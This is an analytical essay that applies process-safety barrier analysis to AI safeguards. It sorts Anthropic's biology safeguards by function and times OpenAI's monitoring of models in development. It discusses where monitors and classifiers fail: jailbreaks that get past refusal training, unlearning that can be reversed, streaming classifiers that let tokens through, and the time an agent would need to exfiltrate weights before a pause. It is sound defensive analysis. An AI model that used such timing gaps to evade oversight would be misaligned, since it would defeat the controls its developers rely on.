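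Sorting safeguards by type of harm links each one to a consequence, near the right-hand end of a bowtie diagram, but doesn't show which cause it would interrupt. For example, a stolen model and a jailbroken one could both lead to the same cyberattack, but a filter on OpenAI's own website would help only against the jailbreak. OpenAI's announcement mentions outside expert advice, but no test of whether safeguards are independent of each other.

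In August 2026 OpenAI grouped its safeguards under monitoring, alignment and security. This grouping is partly functional, since monitoring detects problems and security mostly keeps people or models away from what they shouldn't reach. Alignment, however, is a property that training is supposed to give the model, regardless of which accidents it might help to avoid. Even the functional headings leave out the response to a detection, which is the step that matters most to a barrier analyst. "Monitoring" would cover both a monitor that halts an agent in the middle of a task and one that files a report the next morning.

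Google DeepMind has extended its Frontier Safety Framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. These are again categories of risk or setting. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. It found that OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but that the leadership can override it. Any barrier that includes a human decision needs someone with the authority to make it, so these findings about governance are also relevant to whether some of the barriers are complete.

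The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified risk management criteria. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 16 mitigations from the Code's third draft and classed the draft among the documents that explicitly link mitigations to risks. Linking a mitigation to a risk such as "cyberattack" is less specific than placing it on a path in a bowtie, which needs to start from something like "a user splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts".

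### Five categories from the developers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop advanced AI. Its *Frontier Mitigations* (June 2025) describes five common types of safeguard that members use or are researching.

| Category | Intended effect | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | The model lacks the dangerous knowledge or ability | Filtering the training data, "unlearning" |
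| Behavioural alignment | The model has the ability but declines to use it | Training on examples of refusal |
| Detection and intervention | Automated systems spot harmful use and respond | Content filters, classifiers |
| Access control | Only some people can use some abilities, and the model can reach only some systems | User verification, staged release, sandboxes |
| Supporting ecosystem | Governments and others can defend themselves better | Information sharing, early warning systems |

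This classification is among the closest in use to a classification by function. It leaves out company governance, organisational security and safety culture, so most of its entries could plausibly do something on the path to an accident. Its first two categories also separate a model that lacks the knowledge to help an attacker from one that refuses to help. These controls fail in different ways, because a jailbreak can get past a refusal, but an attacker has to supply any knowledge the model lacks.

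Attackers can often restore dangerous knowledge that developers have removed from a model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users may supply it through the prompt or further training, and that a small dataset may be enough to reverse unlearning. Filtering can also remove useful knowledge, because the biology that helps someone modify a pathogen also helps in developing a vaccine. And a model may still work out dangerous information by combining harmless facts. Developers therefore rely more on safeguards that operate after release, which they find easier to implement and assess.

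The other categories mix functions. A filter that blocks an answer and an alert that an analyst must act on could both count as "detection and intervention", although the category's name suggests that detection comes with a response. Access control includes checking a customer's identity, which keeps some people from using the model, and sandboxing, which limits what an agent can do once it is running. The ecosystem measures are mostly outside the developer's control. Some, such as a warning system that helps a hospital or a power company respond, would belong on the right-hand side of a bowtie for a released model.

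The Forum's members test safeguards individually, which helps them locate a weak component, and in combination, which can reveal weaknesses among components that each work properly alone. They also consider redundancy, but they don't have to prove that their layers are independent, and redundant parts can still fail for the same reason.

### 831 mitigations in four groups

Saeri and colleagues, most of them at MIT or the University of Queensland, chose 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025, including government guidance, research reports and draft laws. They extracted every action that reduces the likelihood or impact of an AI risk, which gave them 831 mitigations. They built categories from four of the documents, tried them on others, and revised them three times. They also tried using language models to extract the entries, but the models sometimes invented, merged or missed items,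 so people did the final extraction.

| Category | Mitigations | Share | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38) |
| Not classified | 16 | 2% | |

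These categories group mitigations by type of activity rather than by what they do in an accident. Saeri and colleagues considered sorting mitigations by stage of development, by who acts and by the risk concerned. They chose a mixture of development stages and a division between technical and human measures because it fitted the most entries. Their definition of a mitigation is about as broad as the definition of a safety control, so it includes training, audits and reports.

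On a generous count, 243 of the 831, or 29%, could be barriers. That count includes the obvious candidates, technical and security measures, plus access management (23), staged deployment (8), monitoring after release (50), incident response (30), and the decision frameworks that include pause commitments (31). Many of these would fail the tests that CCPS and EI apply. The estimate is crude because it counts whole subcategories, and a few barriers may fall outside them. Most of the remainder looks like the supporting activities on the drilling contractor's diagram.

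The counts also depend on how finely each document divides its advice. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology supplied 203 entries and a British government paper supplied 170, together 45% of the total. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 supplied 26, but the American guidance does not necessarily offer eight times as much protection. Similarly, the low count for model alignment, 9 entries, does not mean that alignment is unimportant, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the frequencies that way.

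Seven of the 13 documents link mitigations to risks explicitly, two do so implicitly, and four don't link them at all. The taxonomy doesn't assess how effective the mitigations are or how they interact, so readers can't use it to find entries that share a weakness. Saeri and colleagues call mapping mitigations to risks a critical next step.

### A top score of 34%

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairs of framework and criterion, they published a score, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores date from 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

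The criteria have four parts. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong, and risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures that. Risk governance covers who decides and who checks. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and is the only part mainly about controls. The median company scored 21% on risk treatment, and a company that copied the best practice found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

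Stelling and colleagues want companies to pair each measurable sign of risk with a measurable sign that the safeguards are good enough. If a model reaches a given level on the first measure, the safeguards must reach a given level on the second, and if they can't, the company should pause. The second measure works much like a performance standard for a barrier at a chemical plant. The frameworks were vague in practice. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and companies tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance.

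The total combines things that protect people in very different ways. A company can raise its score by appointing an executive responsible for risk, a criterion on which the median was zero and Anthropic scored 75%. Such an executive may be valuable but doesn't directly block harmful answers. The scores also measure whether a commitment exists in writing, rather than how good it is or whether the company keeps it, and Stelling and colleagues list both points among their limitations. These limitations don't make the scoring careless, because it measures how well a company has documented its risk management rather than how likely an accident is.

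### Letter grades and "detection is not prevention"

The Future of Life Institute's assessment is broader but less detailed. For the Summer 2026 edition of its Index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators collected up to 3 June. The experts chose their own weights, and the Institute averaged the results. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

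One of the six areas is safety frameworks, and its four indicators have the same names as SaferAI's four parts. Anthropic came first in both assessments, but its B- in one looks like a better result than its 34% in the other. Part of the difference may come from Anthropic's new policy, which appeared between the two assessments. The scales also differ, and neither has a natural zero or pass mark.

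The Index advises Anthropic to treat prevention as seriously as interpretability and detection, which is barrier thinking, although the Index doesn't use that vocabulary. The reviewers had doubts about two popular lines of research, interpretability and reading the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They objected that "detection is not prevention". Both methods can reveal a problem without preventing it, as a gas alarm does with a leak.

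The grades don't separate monitoring from prevention. None of the 37 indicators is specifically about prevention, and one of them, "Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions", covers both monitoring a model and restraining it. A company with many monitoring systems could receive the same mark on that indicator as a company with a few strong restraints. The reviewers noted the difference in their comments, but the letter grades don't show it.

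### Why lists and scores are still worth having

Lists and scores let outsiders compare companies. SaferAI applied the same 65 criteria to every company and found that one adopting every leading practice would score 54%, so a much better framework is possible using only commitments that some competitor has already made. Repeating the same indicators also shows change over time. Between the last two editions of the Index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Two companies' bowties would be much harder to compare, since each company chooses its own top events and threats.

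Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public grades, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators.

A specific promise is easier to check than an argument. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, used to include making the company's own red teaming better at finding jailbreaks than outsiders working for rewards. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had tested an automated system on 8 questions against 3 generations of its biological weapons classifiers, and that the system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations. Anthropic judged its own results, but it had said beforehand what would count as success. Specific wording also matters in law. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although it remains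 unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator could more easily show that a promised classifier was missing than that an argument about acceptable risk was weak.

Lists are also quick to publish, because their writers don't have to agree on every route to an accident or wait for failure data that may not exist. And they can reveal less to an attacker than a full bowtie diagram, which would show the weakest path if it gave a failure rate for each barrier. Anthropic already removes details from its public roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers. A company could draw the detailed diagram for itself and its reviewers and publish only a summary.

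A list of controls is still useful if someone later wants to sort it. The drilling contractor's diagram was bad, but it already included most of what belonged on a better version.

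## Sorting one set of AI safeguards by function

Anthropic has published enough about its safeguards against biological weapons for an outsider to sort them. Its February 2026 Risk Report covers them under seven headings: real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence, rapid response and model weight security. The blogger thezvi (2026) found in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report mostly repeats the earlier account of the classifiers. Other Anthropic documents add refusal training, account bans, red-teaming and pre-release evaluations, for a total of eleven.

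The sorting below is this reference's own application of the CCPS and EI rules. Anthropic doesn't sort its safeguards this way, and another analyst might classify some of them differently. The public list may also be incomplete, because only Anthropic's full-time employees, board and oversight trust can read the full version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026).

### Choosing the path

The hazard is a model that knows a lot of biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to design a new one. Anyone can use Fable, which has the stricter safeguards, but only people and organisations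 that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos directly. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the November versions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The top event is "a user obtains substantial help towards a biological weapon". Like petrol first spilling from a tank, this happens before anyone has been hurt. In the table below, a single answer counts as substantial help if it removes a serious obstacle.

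The threat is a person with a basic technical background who asks Fable for this help through an ordinary account. Someone who steals the model, or who misuses approved access to Mythos, poses a different threat and needs a separate line on the diagram.

| Safeguard | What it does | When it acts | Could it stop this path alone? | What it relies on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Declines the request | Before | Yes | The model recognising the danger | Prevention barrier |
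| Real-time classifiers | Block the answer or pass the request to a weaker model | Before | Yes | Accurate detection, and a safe response from the weaker model | Prevention barrier |
| After-the-fact monitoring | Finds misuse in past conversations | After | No | Stored conversations, and someone to act on the findings | Part of a barrier |
| Account bans | Cut off further help | After | No | Monitoring, and a quick decision | Part of a barrier (with monitoring, a mitigation barrier) |
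| Customer vetting | Decides who may use Mythos | Before | No, because Fable is open to all | Honest applications and careful checks | Prevention barrier on another path |
| Bug bounty | Pays outsiders to find weaknesses | Any time | No | Repairs | Degradation control |
| Red-teaming | Tests the safeguards by attacking them | Any time | No | Skilled testers, and repairs | Degradation control |
| Threat intelligence | Investigates how attackers use the models | Mostly after | No | Bans, repairs and other organisations | Degradation control |
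| Rapid response | Repairs a safeguard after someone finds a weakness | After discovery | No | Prompt discovery | Degradation control |
| Pre-release evaluations | Measure what the model could help with | Before release | No | Managers who act on the results | General management |
| Model weight security | Keeps people from stealing the model | Before | No, because this person steals nothing | Access rules and computer security | Prevention barrier on another path |

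### Two barriers before the answer

Anthropic uses human feedback and a constitution, a written set of principles for the model's behaviour, to train Claude to avoid harmful answers. The model detects the danger, chooses to refuse and then refuses. If this works as designed, the person asking gets no help and nobody else needs to act, so refusal training passes the test for a prevention barrier.

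How well the barrier works is a separate question. According to the September system card, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though the safety instructions on Anthropic's own website improved the results. These tests covered harmful requests in general, not just biology, so they don't give a failure rate for this path. They do show that the barrier can be tested, which is required for it to count as auditable.

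The second barrier is a set of real-time classifiers, which are also AI models. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic described a classifier that updates its score as Claude writes, rather than waiting for the whole answer. A classifier with a rule for interrupting the answer performs all three steps of an active barrier.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Fable passes some requests to Opus 5, a less capable model, instead of refusing them outright. These "dual-use" requests could serve either legitimate science or weapons work, and they include virology, toxicology and molecular design. Opus 5 is then part of the barrier, which holds only if Opus 5 can't or won't give substantial help, so an auditor would have to test the classifier and Opus 5 together.

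The number of blocked requests is a poor measure of this barrier. In August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). If nearly all the lost blocks had fallen on students and working biologists, the protection on this path would hardly have changed. A better measure would be the share of dangerous requests the classifiers stopped before and after the change.

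It also matters which safeguard blocked a request. In one case, someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for research on how easily chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and how well it evades the immune system. Anthropic's "systems" blocked the request, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026). "Systems" could mean the model's own refusal, a classifier, or both. The case is evidence that something worked, but an analyst couldn't use it to lower the estimated failure rate of either barrier without knowing which one had acted.

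Analysts could also disagree about whether the block prevented this top event. Help with a grant application might bring in money for dangerous work without making the laboratory work easier. An analyst who counts funding as substantial help would record a success for prevention, while one who counts only technical help would place the case earlier on the path.

### Monitoring and bans form one barrier

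After-the-fact monitoring can be slower and more thorough than the real-time classifiers because no user is waiting for an answer. In one version of the 2024 plans, a small model scans conversations using little compute and sends anything suspicious to a more capable model. But both models see the conversation only after the user has received the answer.

Monitoring alone can't cut off a user, and Anthropic can't ban a user for misuse it hasn't noticed. Monitoring, a person or system that decides to close the account, and the ban itself together make a complete barrier. This barrier acts after the top event, so it is a mitigation barrier.

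How much a ban mitigates harm depends on how much help the person still needs. If a project needs ten equally useful answers and Anthropic closes the account after three, the person has received 30% of the help. If one answer was enough, the ban comes too late to reduce the harm from this event. CCPS and EI allow a mitigation barrier to be only partly effective, so the combination still qualifies, but an analyst should record it as weak against anyone who needs little help.

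Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a figure of 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, or about 7,900 a day, across all kinds of violations. This shows that Anthropic can close many accounts, but a performance standard for this barrier would need a time limit, such as "within one hour of the first dangerous answer". Anthropic also keeps some discretion in the decision step, because it says it *may* act when it learns of a violation.

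News reports can blur the difference between the two sides of the diagram. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) says Anthropic "blocked" scientists who had already used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In the chikungunya case, the same verb refers to a request that Anthropic's systems stopped, and only this second use clearly describes prevention.

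### Four controls that keep the barriers working

A bug bounty, red-teaming, threat intelligence and rapid response all help Anthropic find or fix weaknesses in its safeguards, but none of them directly blocks an answer. If the refusal training and the classifiers both failed, a bug bounty would not stop the answer from reaching the user.

They can still greatly affect how often the barriers fail. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* (2026), the bug bounty covers weaknesses in the classifier systems. For red-teaming, the company has worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that giving the government testers direct access to the classifiers' scores helped them refine their attacks, and that testers who worked with the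 company over a long period could uncover more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation would.

Controls with the same function can differ greatly in value. After reading the August report, thezvi concluded that the UK institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. If that is right, losing the institute's help would probably do more damage than losing another source, although each counts as one entry on a list.

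Finding a weakness helps only if someone repairs it. Under the 2024 plans, rapid response includes retraining the classifiers and testing them against newly discovered patterns. If a repair can't be ready at once, Anthropic can adjust the model's instructions until it is. The bounty and red-teaming therefore provide the detection in a maintenance cycle, and rapid response the action. An analyst could reasonably draw all of this as one degradation control attached to the classifiers instead of several.

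Threat intelligence is harder to classify because the team does several jobs. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers activity in seven areas of harm, including biological misuse, between December 2025 and August 2026. In each case the company disrupted the activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate. The disruption belongs with monitoring and bans. A warning to the authorities could start another mitigation barrier, but the police or a health agency would have to complete it. The table classifies the remaining job, strengthening the safeguards.

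Pre-release evaluations would be part of a prevention barrier if a bad result led Anthropic to withhold the model. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a dangerous ability and released the model with safeguards. The evaluation helped managers decide which safeguards the model needed, so in this case it belongs to general management. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* also describes evaluations as informing release decisions and the design of other safeguards. However, GovAI sorts safeguards by level and groups monitoring and access control under the "deployment level". This shows where in the system each safeguard operates, but not whether it can stop anything.

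### Vetting replaces a barrier more than it adds one

Customer vetting does nothing to stop the person on this path, because anyone can use Fable without going through Anthropic's programme for life scientists. It therefore doesn't add a layer in front of the classifiers here. Vetting is a prevention barrier on the path that starts with someone applying for Mythos in order to misuse it, because rejecting the application can stop the threat completely.

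An approved biologist gets a model with some of the biology safeguards relaxed. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic said it would consider how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial the intended work would be. It called this vetting a "compensating control" because it makes up for adjusting the other safeguards. Vetting and the strict classifiers both appear on the list, but they work largely as alternatives, since most users face the strict classifiers without vetting and approved users face looser restrictions after it.

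A separate path for contractors, which covered about 50,000 people, had vetting but no biological classifiers for 11 months. Constantin reported that Anthropic left the vetting to outside vendors. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the classifiers' own logs, so dangerous exchanges would not have reached human reviewers through those logs. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no misuse that had given an attacker usable help.

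Model weight security can stop someone from taking the model and running it outside Anthropic's systems, where the company's classifiers and bans would no longer apply. It doesn't affect a person who types a question into Fable.

### Eleven safeguards, three barriers

Four of the eleven safeguards make up the three barriers that apply to an ordinary user of Fable. Refusal training and the real-time classifiers can prevent the top event, and monitoring combined with a ban can mitigate it. Of the other seven safeguards, four are degradation controls, two are barriers on other paths, and one is general management.

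The seven headings in the February report include even fewer barriers on this path, since only the real-time classifiers form a complete one. Monitoring needs a response to form a barrier, and the other five are either degradation controls or barriers elsewhere. The headings omit refusal training, one of the two barriers that act before the user gets an answer. A reader relying on that list alone would overcount the supporting controls and miss a barrier.

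Finding three barriers isn't alarming, since CCPS and EI typically find one to five on each path. The lower number also doesn't mean Anthropic should drop the other safeguards. The petrol tank's high-level trip would soon become unreliable without testing, and the classifiers could become outdated without red-teaming and repairs.

The number could still be too high, because counting two prevention barriers assumes that the refusal training and the classifiers share no significant weakness. If the same request would defeat both, they would count as one barrier under the rules. The classifiers that read requests and those that read answers already count as one barrier in the table, because similar AI models may make the same mistakes.

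### When a ban counts as prevention

A ban is hard to classify because it both responds to past misuse and prevents future misuse. Suppose someone obtains dangerous information about a weapon from Fable on Monday. Anthropic finds the conversation through monitoring on Tuesday and closes the account on Wednesday. When the same person tries to ask for help with a different weapon the following week, they can't.

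The ban is mitigation on the path to Monday's answer, because it may keep the person from getting more help with the first weapon but can't take back what they have already learned. The same ban, with the same monitoring and closed account, is prevention on the path to next week's answer, because it acts before that answer exists.

Drawing the ban on both sides of a single diagram and counting it twice would be a mistake, because its usefulness against a later attempt adds no extra protection during the first. An analyst can handle this by drawing one line for a first attempt and another for a repeat attempt by someone Anthropic has already caught. The first line has two prevention barriers, and the second has three if the ban holds.

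The distinction matters when a company reports its results. A quick ban can prevent much of the harm if most dangerous users make many attempts. But if the typical danger is one person who needs one answer, a company could ban a record number of users and prevent almost no harm. Bans also do little to stop other people who might try the same thing, unless Anthropic uses the case to improve its classifiers.

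### Moving the top event

Some verdicts also change if the analyst picks a different top event. The table below shows the verdicts for an earlier top event and a later one. It lists classifiers that read requests separately from those that read answers because they act at different times.

| Safeguard | Top event: the model begins a dangerous answer | Top event: a user obtains substantial help | Top event: someone completes a weapon |
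|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Prevention | Prevention | Prevention |
| Classifier that reads requests | Prevention | Prevention | Prevention |
| Classifier that reads answers | Mitigation | Prevention | Prevention |
| Monitoring with a ban | Mitigation | Mitigation | Prevention, if the person still needs the model |
| Warning to the authorities | Part of a mitigation barrier | Part of a mitigation barrier | Part of a prevention barrier |

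Across the table, the number of safeguards that count as prevention rises from two to three and then to as many as four, although Anthropic has changed none of them. The petrol tank's bund likewise became prevention when the top event moved to the river.

The stricter test for the later event limits this effect, because a prevention barrier must be able to stop the threat completely. A ban that leaves someone with three useful answers out of ten easily qualifies as mitigating the help, but it qualifies as preventing the weapon only if the seven missing answers are essential and the person can't get them anywhere else.

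Choosing a late top event also brings in obstacles that no AI company created. Thezvi gives the August report's estimates for new weapons made by well-resourced groups, a separate danger from the one sorted here. Each group has a 1% to 10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a successful weapon has a 5% to 20% chance per decade of being used. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group per decade that such a weapon is made and used. Thezvi thinks some of the estimates are much too low. Even if they are right, they describe how rarely groups attempt, complete and use such weapons, and are little evidence of how well a classifier works.

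The point at which the top event occurs can change even if its wording doesn't, because "substantial" is vague. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks that long-running use of AI probably adds more risk than a single exchange. If substantial help means weeks of guidance, monitoring could find the first conversation and a ban could end the project before the top event, so together they would be a prevention barrier. Thezvi objects that a single exchange could make a large difference to someone stuck on only one problem. In line with this objection, one sufficiently useful answer counts as substantial in the table of eleven safeguards.

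This choice also fits the definition of a top event as the moment when someone loses control of the hazard. Anthropic can withhold the answer until it reaches the user. After that, the company can close the account, repair the classifier and call the authorities, but it can't take back what the user has learned.

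## When detection is counted as prevention

An active barrier has to detect a problem, decide on a response and act on it, so a gas detector, an operator's assessment and a shutdown valve make one barrier, as Krishna and colleagues point out. Counting them as three greatly understates the risk. Suppose each part fails one time in ten, independently of the others. If each could stop the gas alone, all three would fail in only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of leaks, or one in 1,000. But the gas stops only when all three work, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% of the time. The system therefore fails in about 27% of leaks, roughly 270 times as often as three separate barriers would.

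Monitoring of AI agents can look like three layers too. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) draws on AI companies' documents and research papers to describe how a company might monitor the agents it uses internally. AI monitors read the agents' work, a second stage filters and summarises what they find, and people audit a limited share of it. All three stages help detect a problem or decide what to do about it, but stopping the agent takes a further step.

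*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards for AI in biology, warns that logs are useful only if some process examines them, and recommends connecting monitoring directly to incident response. Without that connection, an alert may lead to no action, as in June 2026, when people ignored one in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. A developer that has openly released a model's weights can't withdraw access or enforce monitoring, so it can't stop misuse even if it learns of it.

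### How much time a barrier has

A complete barrier still fails if it works too slowly. Process engineers compare its speed with the process safety time, which EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does nothing. (EEMUA is an association of companies that use engineering equipment.) The condition is simple:

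time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, measure the time available to respond from the moment of the alarm. They estimate it by dividing the gap between the alarm level and the dangerous level by the speed at which the reading changes. The petrol tank from the earlier example is 60 metres across and fills at 300 cubic metres an hour, so its level rises by about 10.6 centimetres an hour. An alarm set 20 centimetres below the overflow point would give the operator about 113 minutes.

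Many processes move much faster. Akintoye and Harrow cite guidance that recommends allowing an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm, because the operator has to notice the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. They simulated three failures at a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for plastics. In one, a compressor's outlet heated from its alarm setting of 80°C to its limit of 120°C. In the others, the pressure in a column rose too far or its liquid level fell too low. All three reached the danger point in well under the recommended time, so an alarm with an operator couldn't count as a protective layer against any of them, even if the alarm worked and the operator was competent.

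Engineers also leave a margin, and a common rule of thumb is that an automatic safety function should respond in less than half the time available. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, considers this somewhat arbitrary, because the margin allows for equipment that slows down with age, and some equipment hardly slows at all. For example, a valve in a dirty pipe may start to stick, while an electrical switch probably won't. He suggests estimating the slowdown for each part and checking that the total response time will still be short enough at the end of the equipment's service.

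The time available also depends on where it is measured from. EEMUA's definition measures it from the failure, while Dearden measures it from when the reading reaches the level that triggers the safety function, since nobody may know when the trouble began. The choice matters for AI monitoring because an agent may misbehave for some time before any monitor detects it.

### OpenAI's two half-hours

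OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives time limits that can be checked against this condition. They apply to a system that monitors models OpenAI is still training and testing. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

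OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

A response that just meets both targets therefore takes an hour, plus the time needed to carry out the pause. It could be much quicker, since both figures are upper limits. But the first half-hour begins only when the system surfaces the activity, and the misbehaviour may have started much earlier. If an agent has already worked unnoticed for three hours, the pause could come more than four hours after it started.

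The table applies a one-hour response to some invented cases. The copying times assume a model that takes up 2 terabytes.

| What the agent does | Time from surfacing to harm | Effect of a pause after one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a password to an outside computer | Seconds | Too late to keep it secret, though staff can change the password |
| Deletes a database | 2 minutes | Too late, though a backup may restore the data |
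| Copies the model's weights at 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | Too late, and the copy is beyond the company's reach |
| Copies the same weights at 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | Stops the copying with about 98% still to go |
| Searches the company's network for a way out | Several days | Stops the search |

In the first three cases, the monitoring system mainly produces a record. In the last two, it can be part of a prevention barrier if the monitor notices the activity and the teams pause it. Under the rule of thumb, a one-hour response would suit only harms that take more than two hours to occur.

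Slowing the threat can help as much as speeding up the response. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes limits on outgoing bandwidth among the controls that protect model weights. In the table, a limit of 100 megabits a second lengthens a theft from 27 minutes to 44 hours. The limit alone wouldn't stop the theft, and a response that takes an hour would be too late without the limit, but together they could form a barrier.

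The decision step is the hardest part of OpenAI's system to assess. Its default is sensible, since doubt is supposed to lead to a pause. But OpenAI writes that the teams are "expected to pause", which leaves the action to people. If nobody answers the page, the activity could continue. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports a stronger rule, under which a process with an unresolved alert is "immediately halted". That would be closer to an automatic trip with a human override. Only this stronger rule would protect against a team that is asleep or reluctant to interrupt an expensive training run.

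With an automatic pause, every false alarm that nobody cleared in time would interrupt research. OpenAI estimates that monitoring already adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored activity.

Monitoring also works only where it is running. OpenAI previously focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every use of tools in training and testing. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or evaluations. On 7 August, it extended the requirement to all other tool use by Astra, a more capable model.

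OpenAI's document also describes barriers that don't depend on an alert. The company has isolated riskier work from the internet, and designed the isolation so that one compromised program or service is not enough to open a way out. If this works as designed, it blocks a theft however quickly it happens.

### Making the threat wait

A classifier that holds each answer until the check is finished meets the timing condition by design. A slow classifier annoys users, but it doesn't let answers reach them unchecked.

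A classifier that checks an answer while the user is reading it can block only the text that hasn't been displayed yet. If the model displays 50 tokens a second and the classifier takes two seconds to react, the user will see about 100 tokens, or perhaps 75 words, before the answer stops. That may be harmless if the dangerous part is a long set of instructions, but not if it is the name of one chemical. Whether the classifier prevents the harm therefore depends on how quickly it reacts and how much a short fragment would help the user.

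Developers can make agents wait as well. *The Perils of Agency* reports interviews with 35 developers at IBM. Seven required users to confirm, approve or revise the agent's actions at certain points, and one developer's agent asked for confirmation before running a deletion command. Because the agent waits, a user who takes ten minutes to refuse still prevents the deletion. Other developers checked one tool's output before passing it to the next service, which similarly keeps an error from spreading during the check.

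Thirteen of the developers used traces, notices, explanations or source references to make an agent's behaviour more visible. These help users understand what happened, but a trace of a deletion doesn't bring back the files. One developer designed the agent's actions so that people could undo them. A trace combined with a working undo function could be a mitigation barrier. The interviews also showed that developers lacked reliable ways to test whether their controls worked, so the list of controls is better evidence of what they tried than of how well it worked.

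In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), David Manheim and Aidan Homewood point out that human approval can be a formality. In some systems, a person is included only to tick a box, with no real room for judgement. They also doubt that people can usefully oversee complex code changes in real time, because even the programmers working on a system often don't understand what a change will do. Making the agent wait for approval solves the timing problem, but the person still has to recognise a bad action.

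### Red-teaming on the wrong side

Two published bowties for AI list methods of finding problems as preventive barriers. The first is a brief example in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024). Its top event is an AI model providing information on how to create dangerous biological weapons. The second is the diagram described earlier from *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, in which people lose effective control over a powerful AI agent.

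The table below tests most of the entries by asking what each would do if it worked as intended and nothing else did.

| Entry | Year of the diagram | Published position | What it does | Better position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | 2024 | Preventive | Keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model | Prevention barrier, if it removes enough |
| Red-teaming | 2024 and 2025 | Preventive | Finds weaknesses or odd behaviour | Degradation control, or the detection step of a barrier |
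| Know-your-customer checks | 2024 | Reactive | Turn an unsuitable customer away | Prevention barrier |
| Censoring outputs | 2024 | Reactive | Blocks an answer | Prevention barrier, if it acts before delivery |
| Limits on computing power | 2025 | Preventive | Restrict what the agent can do | Prevention barrier against some threats |
| Interpretability tools | 2025 | Preventive | Help researchers see what is happening inside a model | Detection step of a barrier |
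| Human-in-the-loop oversight | 2025 | Mitigative | Lets a person refuse an action | Prevention barrier, if the person can refuse in time |

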